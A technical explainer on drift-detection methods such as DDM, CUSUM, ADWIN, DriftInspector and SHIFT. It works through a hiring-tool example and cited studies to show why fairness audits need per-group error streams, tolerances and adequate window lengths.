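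After i cases, the program computes the error rate p since the last alarm and its standard deviation, s = √[p(1 − p)/i]. It stores the values of p and s from the moment at which p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two rules:

warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

alarm if p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

The program also stores the cases themselves from the warning onwards. If the error rate falls again before it reaches the alarm level, the program treats the warning as false. If the rate reaches the alarm level, the program trains a new model on the cases since the warning and starts counting again.

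The paper describes the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence, but those figures apply to a single comparison at a time fixed in advance. DDM repeats the comparison after every case, and the minimum may reflect only a chance run of few errors. Suppose a tool with a constant false-negative rate of 20% rejects only two of the first 30 qualified applicants. The alarm level is then 6.7% + 3 × 4.6%, or 20.3%, and p + s will probably exceed it within about 150 cases, although the error rate hasn't changed. The chance of two or fewer rejections in the first 30 is about 4%. The method has no proven limit on false alarms over a whole stream or on delay. However, Gama and colleagues found that it raised no alarm on a set of census data collected at one point in time.

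DDM is poor at detecting gradual drift and drift that follows a long stable period. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) attributes this to p being an average over all cases since the last drift. If the error rate jumps from 20% to 30%, p reaches the alarm level about 620 cases later when the jump follows 4,500 cases at 20%, and nearly 1,800 cases later when it follows 45,000.

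### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is older than machine learning. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. The analyst chooses a baseline μ, an allowance k and a threshold h. For each new observation x, which may be a single score or the error rate for a month, the program updates one number:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − μ − k).

CUSUM raises an alarm when its sum reaches h. Since the sum can't fall below zero, good months can't keep accumulating to offset later bad months, as they do in a pooled gap. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* points out that CUSUM in effect adds up observations over a window whose length depends on the data. That window begins at the last reset to zero, so an alarm also comes with a rough date for the change.

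The same chapter derives the allowance, k, from the size of the change the analyst wants to detect. For normally distributed observations, k should be half that change, so an allowance of 5 points suits a rise of 10 points.

CUSUM has the strongest theory of the three methods. Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) proposed rules that are optimal in the limit as false alarms become rare. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard, meaning that it has the shortest worst-case average delay of all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least a given length. The proof requires independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Lorden's standard also limits only how often false alarms occur on average, and a CUSUM left running long enough on a stable stream will eventually raise one.

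A rise in the error rate that is smaller than the allowance adds to the sum only by chance. The same is true of gradual drift until it exceeds the allowance, and short recurring episodes may end before the sum reaches the threshold. A wrong baseline can also make the sum grow without any drift. If the analyst enters 20% but the true rate has always been 26%, then with an allowance of 5 points the sum grows by one point a month and reaches 15 after 15 months.

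The Page-Hinkley test does not need a known baseline because it uses the average of all observations so far. For each observation x, the program subtracts this average and an allowance δ from x and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. Gama and colleagues note that a higher λ means fewer false alarms but later or missed detections.

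The drawback is that cases after the change also raise the baseline. Suppose a monthly error rate jumps by 10 points after only three months of data, with an allowance of 5 points and a threshold of 15. The rate exceeds the running average by 7.5 points in the next month, then by 6, then by 5. After the allowance is subtracted, the total reaches only 3.5 points before it starts to fall, so the test never raises an alarm. CUSUM with the correct fixed baseline would reach 15 in the third month at the higher rate. With three years of earlier data, Page-Hinkley would raise an alarm in the fourth month, so it needs a long stable history to detect a lasting change reliably.

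### ADWIN

Both DDM and Page-Hinkley can be slow because old cases dominate their averages. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a window that grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks when it changes. ADWIN, the name of the method, adds each new score to the window and then considers every way of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁. If the average scores of the two parts differ by at least

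ε = √[ln(4n/δ)/(2m)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

the program discards the oldest cases until no cut shows so large a difference. The user chooses δ, which controls the rate of false alarms, but doesn't need to choose a window length. Storing every score and testing every cut would be slow, so a second version, ADWIN2, groups older scores into blocks and tests only the cuts between them. Its memory then grows with the logarithm of the window length.

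The paper proves bounds on false cuts and missed changes. If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability of a cut at that step is at most δ. If the true averages of the window's older and newer parts differ by more than 2ε, the program shortens the window to the newer part or less with probability at least 1 − δ. Both bounds assume independent cases and apply to one step at a time. With δ at 0.002, a common default, the first bound permits up to 12 false cuts on average in 6,000 steps, although the formula is cautious enough that the actual number should be much lower. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period of monitoring.

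This conservative threshold makes ADWIN slow to detect small or gradual changes. With 4,500 older and 1,500 newer cases, ε is 8.5 percentage points, so ADWIN signals a change only if the two error rates differ by more than that. Unlike DDM, ADWIN also responds to falls in the error rate.

### The October drift in the overall rate

In the earlier hiring example, the employer's tool rejects 20% of qualified applicants in both groups until September, and from October rejects 35% of group B's. The false-negative rate for all applicants rises from 20% to 21.5%. An engineer runs CUSUM on this overall monthly rate, with a baseline of 20%, an allowance of 5 points and a threshold of 15 points. From October, each month contributes 21.5 − 20 − 5 = −3.5 points, so without chance variation the sum would stay at zero for as long as the drift lasted. With 500 qualified applicants a month, chance would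 push the rate above 25% in about one month in 35, but the sum would reach 15 only if several such months came close together or one month had an extremely high rate.

The other detectors do no better if the calculation uses true rates. DDM's alarm level at the end of September is 21.8%, but p + s is only 20.9% at the end of the year. p + s reaches the warning level the following July but never the alarm level, because the average can't rise above 21.5%. ADWIN needs a difference, ε, of 8.5 points in December. Waiting doesn't help much, because ε never falls below about 4.7 points with only 4,500 cases from before the change.

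A more sensitive setting is possible. To detect a rise of 1.5 points, the engineer would set CUSUM's allowance to 0.75. The monthly rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, and a standard approximation gives these results:

| Threshold | Average delay after October | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4 months | 21 months |
| 6 points | 8 months | 9 years |
| 15 points | 20 months | about 700 years |

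Many engineers might accept a threshold of 6, but the alarm would show only that the overall error rate had risen a little. The increase could be 1.5 points for everybody or 15 points for a tenth of the applicants, and nothing in the stream distinguishes the two. A moving window removes the average over time but still averages over people, which is also why ADWIN and DDM missed small subgroups in the census experiments.

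Most engineers would use an even less informative stream, errors on all applicants, qualified or not. If one applicant in five is qualified, a rise of 1.5 points in the false-negative rate adds only 0.3 points to the overall error rate. A small fall in the false-positive rate would cancel that increase.

### How the detectors perform in tests

Published comparisons of drift detectors sometimes contradict each other. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) found that, of the detectors that gave any false alarms on streams without drift, DDM and ADWIN gave the fewest. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran DDM at its default settings on stable simulated streams and got false alarms in 80% of runs. ADWIN gave fewer false alarms on those streams but missed 60% of the changes in one kind of stream.

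A detector's results depend partly on the model whose errors it monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on the same simulated data with different learners. False alarms were on average about 238,000 cases apart with one simple learner and about 1,400 apart with a decision tree. So an employer can't apply a published false-alarm rate to its own tool. It would have to measure the rate on its own records, or on simulated streams with similar error rates.

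The larger comparison by Iovine and colleagues covered ten detectors and 16 datasets, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN and CUSUM were among the fastest, while DDM and Page-Hinkley were slower but gave fewer false alarms. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and tuned 14 detectors, each on datasets other than the one they tested it on. When they suddenly changed the correct answers for one class, ADWIN's average rank was 7.1, CUSUM's 9.2, DDM's 9.9 and Page-Hinkley's 10.1. SEED, a less famous detector, had an average rank of 1.1. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual, and Page-Hinkley did badly whatever its settings.

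These results are a reason to try newer detectors, but they are little help in choosing one for an auditor. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each dataset before adding the change, which removed the seasonal patterns and slow trends that occur in real use. They also scored detectors on finding a change in the overall distribution, regardless of whom it affects.

### What the methods take for granted

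All three detectors need the correct answer for each case soon after the prediction. The benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues supplies it immediately. A hiring tool may get it months later for the people it passes, and never for those it rejects. A false-negative rate depends on the outcomes of those rejected applicants. The standard for a correct answer must also stay the same. If the panel that judges applicants becomes stricter in October, the tool's measured error rate may change even though the tool treats applicants as before.

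The guarantees for CUSUM and ADWIN also require independent cases. Applicants often arrive in clusters, such as when a nearby factory closes and its workers send in similar résumés. In an extreme case, if the employer's 500 monthly applicants came in groups of ten and the tool treated everyone in a group alike, the standard error of the monthly rate would be 5.7 points rather than 1.8. A threshold that gives one false alarm in nine years when cases are independent would give false alarms far more often.

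Drift detectors are meant to help people decide when to retrain a model, and DDM includes retraining in its procedure. Oda argues that an alarm doesn't give enough information even for this decision, because it doesn't distinguish concept drift from a change in the mix of inputs. When Oda simulated a change in the mix alone, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 extra labelled cases and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

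### Detecting a change and testing a tolerance

A change detector compares recent results with earlier ones, while an audit compares results with a chosen standard to determine whether the gap exceeded the tolerance, which group it harmed and for how long. The two methods can give different answers even with unlimited data and a separate error rate for each group. The table uses a tolerance of 5 points.

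| False-negative rates | Has a rate changed? | Is the gap outside the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% and B 18% all year | No | Yes, all year |
| Both 20%, then B rises to 23% in October | Yes | No |
| Both 20%, then both rise to 30% in October | Yes | No |
| A 20% and B 28%, then B falls to 20% in October | Yes | Yes, until September |
| Both 20%, then A falls to 10% in October | Yes | Yes, from October |

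The first row is the most serious case for an auditor. The tool rejected group B's qualified applicants nearly twice as often as group A's from its first day of use, so DDM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN would treat the unequal rates as the baseline. Any alarm would be a false one. Running the detector for longer doesn't help, because each further month of data reinforces that baseline.

The last row is a problem for a different reason. Iovine and colleagues define drift detection as one-sided, so that only a rise in errors triggers an alarm, because an improvement needs no action. That definition is sensible for maintaining a model, but a gap also opens if the tool improves only for group A, and a detector that responds only to rises would raise no alarm on either group's stream.

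Duration is also a problem after an alarm. ADWIN drops the older cases, and DDM starts a new count with a new minimum. If the employer investigates and decides not to retrain, the higher error rate becomes the detector's new baseline and the alarms stop. An auditor who counted alarms would find one event in October and couldn't tell whether the gap lasted a week or still exists. The monitor therefore has to keep recording each group's error rate and its distance from the tolerance after the alarm.

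CUSUM is easier to adapt than the others because its baseline doesn't have to come from the tool's past. An auditor can give it the monthly gap instead of an error rate, with a baseline of zero and the tolerance as the allowance. The sum then grows only when the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and a threshold of 15, a constant gap of 8 points adds 3 points a month and causes an alarm in the fifth month, even though the gap hasn't changed. A constant gap of 4 points would cause an alarm only by chance. A second sum with the sign of the gap reversed would cover harm to group A. This version directly tests whether the gap exceeds the tolerance, but it requires an estimate of each group's error rate every month.

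## Running drift detectors on each group

An auditor can use the same detectors to follow groups by changing only the input. The auditor replaces the single stream of errors with a separate stream for each group and error type, so two groups and two error types make four streams. The auditor can also subtract one group's error rate from the other's in each window and run the detector on the difference.

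### The October drift in group B's own stream

The employer's engineer now runs CUSUM on group B's monthly false-negative rate, which rises from 20% to 35% in October. The baseline is still 20%, the allowance 5 points and the threshold 15 points. October adds 35 − 20 − 5 = 10 points to the sum. November adds another 10, which brings the sum to 20 points and past the threshold in the second month of the drift.

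The table gives the results for the other detectors with their earlier settings, again without chance variation.

| Detector | Alarm on the rate for all qualified applicants | Alarm on group B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Never | November |
| Page-Hinkley | Never | November |
| DDM | Never | Early January |
| ADWIN | Never | After about 26 months |

ADWIN is slow to detect drift in group B because its threshold depends on the number of cases, and group B has few. With 450 older and 150 newer cases at the end of December, the two error rates would have to differ by 25 percentage points for ADWIN to signal a change. Splitting the stream by group therefore helps only if the detector can find drift in a small number of cases.

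Monitoring group B separately increases the noise, but it increases the measured drift more. With 50 qualified applicants a month, group B's rate has a standard error of 5.7 points, about three times the 1.8 points of the overall rate. The drift is ten times as large, at 15 points instead of 1.5. In general, if only one group drifts and it has a fraction q of the positive cases, monitoring it separately multiplies the ratio of drift to noise by 1/√q. This factor is 3.2 for group B but only 1.4 for a group with half the positive cases.

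If applicants are independent and the baseline is right, CUSUM on group B's rate takes about two months on average to detect the drift and gives a false alarm roughly once in 20 years. On the overall rate, CUSUM took eight months at the setting that gives a false alarm every nine years. The overall rate is still worth monitoring, because it works better than group B's rate when the tool gets worse for everybody and group B's stream contains only a tenth of the evidence.

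### Splitting errors by type

Researchers divided error streams by type before they divided them by group. Wang and Abraham (2015) pointed out in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* that a classifier's overall error rate can stay constant while one kind of error replaces another. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants are qualified. At first the tool rejects 50 of these and passes 150 unqualified people. Later it rejects 150 qualified people and passes 50 unqualified ones. It makes 200 errors both times, so DDM has no change to detect, but the false-negative rate has risen from 25% to 75%.

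Their detector, Linear Four Rates, follows four shares of correct decisions: among qualified applicants, among unqualified applicants, among those the tool passes and among those it rejects. Each new case belongs to two of these categories, and the program updates both:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (1 if the decision was right, 0 if it was wrong).

With these weights, each value reflects roughly the last ten cases in its category. To decide whether a value is unusual, the program simulates many streams whose true rate is constant and equal to the category's average so far. It raises an alarm if the value is more extreme than nearly all the simulated ones. Like DDM, it also has a lower warning level, and after an alarm it retrains the model on the cases since the warning.

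Wang and Abraham simulated 100 streams with the change described above. Linear Four Rates detected the change within 200 cases in 91 streams, and DDM detected it in none. A variant of DDM that tracks only the true-positive rate of the rarer class detected it in 43, but gave 165 false alarms before the change, against 10 for Linear Four Rates. These comparisons favor Linear Four Rates, since Wang and Abraham say they chose the settings to show its advantage. Even so, it detected only 16 to 38 changes per 100 streams in three other simulations, where the two classes were equally common.

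The method's rates still combine the groups, so the October drift would change the relevant one by only 1.5 points. An auditor would have to run the method separately on each group, which makes eight rates for two groups. Four of these also change when qualified applicants become more common, as selection rates do. In the earlier example, where group A's qualified share doubled, the share of passed applicants who are qualified would rise from 82% to 92%, although the error rates stayed the same. An auditor of error rates should leave those four out or interpret their alarms separately.

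### Watching the rates or the gap

A chart of the gap answers the audit's question directly, but it can show progress when nobody is better off. Suppose the tool rejects 20% of group A's qualified applicants and 28% of group B's until September, then 28% of both. The gap falls from 8 points to zero. CUSUM on the gap, with a baseline of zero and an allowance of 5 points, would stop rising in October and fall back below its threshold of 15 in December. The tool would reject no fewer qualified members of group B and 36 more of group A every month, a deterioration that group A's own stream would show.

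Detectors that monitor each group's error rate for increases miss a gap that opens because the classifier improves only for group A. They also raise alarms when the classifier gets worse for both groups equally, even though the gap is unchanged.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a rule for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Within each group, the rule sets a minimum for the share of positive predictions that are correct and another for the share of negative predictions that are correct. This is stricter than setting minimums for all patients together, but a hospital may need to collect more data on each group to choose them, which could delay the launch. Correcting for the number of groups tested also makes real changes harder to detect.

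DDM and ADWIN update after every case. They can track a group's error rate this way, but not the gap between two groups, because each applicant belongs to only one of them. Measuring the gap requires a window that contains positive cases from both groups. Once an auditor has counted those cases, the same counts give both the rates and the gap, so there is little reason to record only one. The auditor can use the gap to decide whether the tool fails the audit, and the rates to see which group's treatment changed.

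### Choosing a baseline and a threshold for the gap

The most detailed test of CUSUM on a gap between groups uses simulated patients. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) simulated 16 diseases with three random seeds each, giving 48 runs. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The monitor compared patients who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with patients who had commercial insurance. The first group made up about 30% of the patients.

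In each window, the program calculated the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the absolute gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The average over the first eight windows became the baseline, and the allowance was half a point. Roy and colleagues set the alarm threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the gap in those windows, with a minimum of 15 points. From window 20, they gradually lowered the model's scores for truly ill patients in the disadvantaged group, so that the model missed more of them.

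| Threshold | Changes detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Average run between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 | 52 windows |

Doubling the threshold made false alarms about five times rarer and lost only three detections. However, the average delay is an underestimate, because it excludes the runs in which the monitor never detected the change. At the highest threshold, even the changes it caught took about 3,400 patients on average to detect.

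The average of 52 windows between false alarms is misleading for another reason. Each run had only 12 monitored windows before the change, so no one could have observed a gap that long. The average is the total number of these windows across all runs, 576, divided by the 11 false alarms. Three runs produced all 11 alarms, and the other 45 had none.

Roy and colleagues found that the errors depended much more on the random seed than on the disease. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The seed with the missed changes had the noisiest baseline windows. The noise made the change harder to detect, and it also led the rule to give that seed the highest threshold. The seed with the false alarms had lower and more variable baselines, which can make the sum grow without any drift.

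For example, averaging a gap with a standard deviation of 5 points over eight windows gives a baseline with a standard error of 1.8 points, more than three times the allowance. If the baseline is too low by two standard errors, the sum grows by about 3 points per window and passes 31 points, the average threshold at the middle setting, after about ten windows. A longer baseline period would reduce this error, and a larger allowance would make it matter less.

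An organisation that tunes a threshold at one hospital and uses it at another can therefore get a very different alarm rate, even if neither hospital has any drift. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating the monitor on stable data from the population where it will run, and recalibrating it when that population changes. However, the evidence for the cohort effect comes from only three seeds, so the 48 runs are not 48 independent tests of it.

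Roy and colleagues' baseline is also a questionable standard for an audit. For the two seeds whose averages they report, the baseline gap was 19 and 22 points, so the monitor treated a gap of about 20 points as normal and tested only for increases. Recalibrating after the population changes could make an even wider gap the baseline.

A fixed tolerance avoids this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor 21 combinations of model and dataset after a program adjusted the models' decision thresholds to make selection rates more equal. The sum grew when the gap in selection rates exceeded 11 points (a tolerance of 10 plus an allowance of 1), and an alarm went off once the sum passed 10 points. Nine combinations set off the alarm within two steps because the adjustment had never brought the gap within the tolerance. In one of them,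 the adjustment had reduced the gap from 29 to 19 points, which would look like a success in a simple before-and-after comparison.

Narla then simulated each model's gap gradually returning 60% of the way to its original size. This caused five more alarms, seven to eight steps after the return began. The remaining seven combinations never set off an alarm. In one of them, the gap rose to 13 points, but too late for enough excess to accumulate.

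Tiny groups distorted at least one of the immediate alarms. For one income model, the largest gap after the adjustment was 37 points, but it fell to 8 points when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. A fixed tolerance does not protect against errors in the estimated gap.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

To run a separate stream for each group, the auditor must name the groups in advance. An auditor who compares men with women could miss a change that affects only young women in private employment, as in the census example. Giobergia and de Alfaro built DriftInspector to search for such subgroups. It first lists every combination of characteristics that covers a minimum share of the training data. In the Adult census data they used, which covers 48,842 people, a minimum of 1% gives 192,099 subgroups. These overlap, since the same person can count as a woman,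 as a private employee and as both.

DriftInspector then compares two windows of cases, a reference window from a period when the model worked as expected and a current window. For each subgroup and window, it counts the right predictions, a, and the wrong ones, b. It treats the subgroup's true accuracy as uncertain and describes it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. The mean and variance are

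μ = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2) and ν = μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 3).

Adding one to each count prevents the variance from being zero in a small subgroup where every prediction was right. The program then calculates

t = |μ_ref − μ_cur| / √(ν_ref + ν_cur),

which is the size of the change relative to its uncertainty. It reports drift if t exceeds 5 in any subgroup. A user can replace accuracy with another rate, such as the false-positive rate, by changing which cases it counts.

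To test the method, Giobergia and de Alfaro divided half of the census data into 30 batches of about 800 people. They left the first ten batches unchanged. In each experiment with drift, they chose a subgroup at random and reversed the correct answers for some of its members. The number of reversed answers grew from the 11th batch to the 20th and then stayed level. The reference window contained five of the early batches, and the current window contained five of the late ones. They also ran an equal number of experiments without drift.

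DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the changes, compared with 25.3% for DDM and 45.4% for ADWIN. It gave false alarms in 1.6% of the runs without drift, compared with 1.8% for DDM and none for ADWIN. Nearly all of its advantage came from subgroups with less than about 10% of the cases, as the 1/√q rule would suggest. In a second test, on photographs that were blurred for one subgroup, DriftInspector missed 1.8% of the changes and DDM missed 12.1%.

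The method is less precise about which subgroup changed. In one experiment with the photographs, the subgroup that Giobergia and de Alfaro had altered ranked only 17th by t. Many of the subgroups ranked above it were smaller ones inside it. An investigator would still have looked at people affected by the change, but could have described the affected group too narrowly.

The threshold of 5 is high because the program examines so many subgroups, and a high threshold makes it less sensitive to a change in any one of them. With January to September as the reference window and October to December as the current one, the formula gives t = 3.5 for group B in the employer's data, so DriftInspector would not report the 15-point rise. It would need about 420 of group B's qualified applicants after the change, or more than eight months of data, while CUSUM needed two months. An auditor who knows in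 advance which groups matter should therefore give each its own stream and use a search to find others.

### Finding out why a subgroup changed

An alarm for a subgroup does not show whether the meaning of the inputs changed or only their mix, which was Oda's objection to drift detectors in general. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, address this with SHIFT, a method that compares a model's errors in two settings. The settings can be two places or two periods. For any subgroup, SHIFT divides the change in the error rate into two parts:

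change = (new mix, old relation − old mix, old relation) + (new mix, new relation − new mix, old relation).

The "mix" part is the effect of different people or circumstances, which change the inputs within the subgroup. The "relation" part is the effect of concept drift, which changes how the correct answers depend on those inputs.

The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest increase in errors worth investigating. SHIFT then uses part of the data to predict where errors have increased by more than this amount. For concept drift, everyone with such a predicted increase forms the candidate subgroup. SHIFT tests whether the increase is real on the rest of the data, because a search through enough subgroups is likely to find one that looks bad by chance.

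If the test confirms the problem, a second stage tests whether a change in only a few inputs, such as age or employment, could explain the increase in errors. SHIFT lists an explanation as possible if the data do not contradict it. With little data, too many explanations remain, so a person has to investigate them.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected concept drift in a subgroup 56% of the time and a change in the mix 94% of the time. The better of two general tests for differences in data detected them 26% and 46% of the time. SHIFT still missed almost half of the cases of concept drift, even with more data than many employers have.

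Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a real case, in which they moved a model trained at an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats poorer patients. The model's accuracy in predicting readmission fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup SHIFT found, which contained 41.8% of the patients. SHIFT linked this drop to the number of earlier emergency visits, and an investigation showed that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. Retraining the model might have hidden this error, but the researchers corrected it, and the change in the mix of inputs then no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

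A second study moved a model of public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the subgroup and demographic inputs that SHIFT had identified raised its score on a standard ranking measure from 69.2 to 74.8, while retraining it for everyone raised the score to 73.0. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update was better overall. But retraining for everyone also made the model worse for some people it had previously served well, so a repair can itself cause fairness drift.

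SHIFT compares two datasets and doesn't identify when a change began, so it is more useful after an alarm than as a monitor. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for medical models. The method searches for the subgroup above a minimum size whose results differ most between two dates. The paper lists gradual drift as an unsolved problem for this approach. The employer could use such a method in January to compare the last quarter with the rest of the year, but someone would first have to suspect a change during the year.

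### Drift that the researchers made themselves

Apart from SHIFT's comparisons between places, the performance figures above come from changes that the researchers created, because real data seldom records when each change began and whom it affected. Researchers need that information to calculate how many changes a detector misses.

The artificial changes are often simpler and larger than those an auditor would look for. In the photograph experiment that ranked the altered subgroup 17th, that subgroup's accuracy fell by 62 points, whereas the employer's drift is 15 points. The experiments also usually change only one group, on a known date, but in real use several groups' error rates may change at once by different amounts.

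The periods without drift are also unusually stable. Giobergia and de Alfaro shuffled the records before each experiment, and Roy and colleagues drew their patients from a fixed simulation. Neither design includes seasons or clusters of similar cases, so the measured false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be on real streams. The advantage of separate streams for small groups is more trustworthy, because it follows from how averages work and does not depend on one dataset.

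Some experiments that researchers describe as tests for subgroups do not change any group's error rate. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) ran CUSUM on the share of positive mammograms that a model identified in each batch. They created drift by adding or removing images from one subgroup, so the mix of patients changed but the model's performance within each subgroup did not, apart from chance variation. An alarm in this design is useful because it shows that a larger share of patients now comes from a group on which the model performs poorly, but it does not show that the gap between groups has changed. The researchers may have preferred a single stream to one per group because some groups were very small. Only 19 of the 7,346 positive mammograms came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

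Giobergia and de Alfaro report one test on a real stream with no artificial change. They trained a spam filter on the earliest third of 33,716 emails from the Enron collection, which covers December 1999 to September 2005, and applied it to the rest. The filter's overall false-positive rate did not increase, but the rate for legitimate emails containing the words "date" or "schedule" rose from about zero to more than 80%. They read the messages and found that the company had started sending automated internal emails with those words, which the old filter marked as spam. The example shows that, in real use, a group's error rate can rise severely while the overall rate stays stable. It can't show how often DriftInspector would find such a change, because nobody has a list of the other changes in those emails.

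## Window length, sampling noise and repeated checks

Measuring each group separately reveals drift only if every window contains enough cases. With short windows, chance alone can produce a large gap, and a small gap can go undetected for years. Each additional window is also another opportunity for a false alarm.

### The standard error of a gap

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far chance typically moves it from the true value. If a window contains n_A qualified applicants from group A and n_B from group B, and the tool rejects them at the rates r_A and r_B, the standard error of the gap is

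s = √[r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B].

The employer has 450 qualified applicants a month from group A and 50 from group B. If the tool rejects 20% of each group, the standard error s for one month is √(0.16/450 + 0.16/50), or 6.0 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, which is zero here.

| Window | Qualified applicants in group B | Standard error | 95% margin | Chance that the measured gap exceeds 5 points |
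|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 50 | 6.0 | ±11.7 | 40% |
| Quarter | 150 | 3.4 | ±6.7 | 15% |
| Half-year | 300 | 2.4 | ±4.8 | 4% |
| Year | 600 | 1.7 | ±3.4 | 0.4% |

A monitor that compared each month's measured gap with a 5-point tolerance would therefore fail this tool in about five months a year, even though the tool's true gap is zero.

Only qualified applicants count towards n_A and n_B. As Roy and colleagues point out, the effective sample size for a gap in true-positive rates is the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not its total size. They simulated 15 ways of dividing patients, such as by income or housing, and counted the diseases for which each division showed a statistically significant gap. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap and 0.78 with its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect. So which gaps are significant depends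 partly on how large the groups are.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a group has five qualified applicants in a month and the tool rejects none of them, the estimated rate and its estimated variance are both zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) therefore uses the normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian interval for small ones. The Bayesian interval stays wide when there are few cases.

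Even large samples leave a lot of noise in monthly figures. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which mortgage borrowers will repay early, using 20,000 loans a month, and found that the models' ranking accuracy varied from month to month. Xu then kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, but simulated which of the loans were repaid early, holding the relation between score and outcome fixed. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the variance in monthly accuracy between 2004 and 2015, and 70% in later years. The intervals around these figures are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but chance and the changing mix of loans probably explain most of the monthly movement.

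### Choosing a window length

Suppose a gap of d opened m months ago and the monitor uses a window of W months. Let s₁ be the standard error for one month. If the window is no longer than the drift, it measures the full gap with a standard error of s₁/√W, so the ratio of gap to noise is

d√W/s₁,

which rises as the window gets longer. Once the window is longer than the drift, the older months dilute the gap to d × m/W, and the ratio becomes

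d × m/(s₁√W),

which falls as the window gets longer. The best window is therefore exactly as long as the drift has lasted. The table applies this to the 15-point gap that opened in October, measured at the end of December. The standard errors are a little larger than before because group B's rate is now closer to 50%.

| Window ending in December | Expected gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | Excess over 5 points ÷ standard error |
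|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Three months | 15 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Six months | 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Twelve months | 3.75 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |

For detecting that the gap differs from zero, one month of data is about as informative as the whole year, and the quarter is much more informative than either. Only the quarter gives good evidence that the gap is outside the tolerance. But to choose the quarter, the auditor would have to know that the drift began in October, which is what the monitor is meant to detect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note the same problem for detectors with a limited window, because the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change.

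The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size. If an auditor reports a gap whenever the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, then

power ≈ Φ(|g|/s − 1.96),

where g is the true gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the October gap, power is 57% with one month of data and 96% with three. To reach 80%, a common target, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors. The next table gives the number of cases this requires if group A's rate is 20% and group A has nine times as many qualified applicants as group B.

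| True gap | Qualified applicants needed from group B | Time at 50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 1 month |
| 15 points | 85 | Under 2 months |
| 10 points | 180 | 3–4 months |
| 5 points | 640 | 13 months |
| 4 points | 980 | 20 months |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 34 months |

Detecting a gap half as large takes nearly four times as many cases. An employer with 200 qualified applicants a year from group B, and the same ratio between the groups, would need a little over three years to detect a 5-point gap reliably. Some drift is too brief for any window to detect reliably. If a 10-point gap lasts two months at the larger employer, even a window that covers exactly those two months has only about a 55% chance of detecting it.

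In *Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning*, Lammers, Hinder and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of window can affect a result. They applied FABBOO, the learning algorithm that controls the cumulative gap, to an altered set of student records and averaged the absolute gap over windows of 251 to 1,151 cases with different amounts of overlap. The average gap in true-positive rates ranged from roughly 2 to 9 points depending only on window length and overlap, so someone who wanted a good score could look for a window that gave one.

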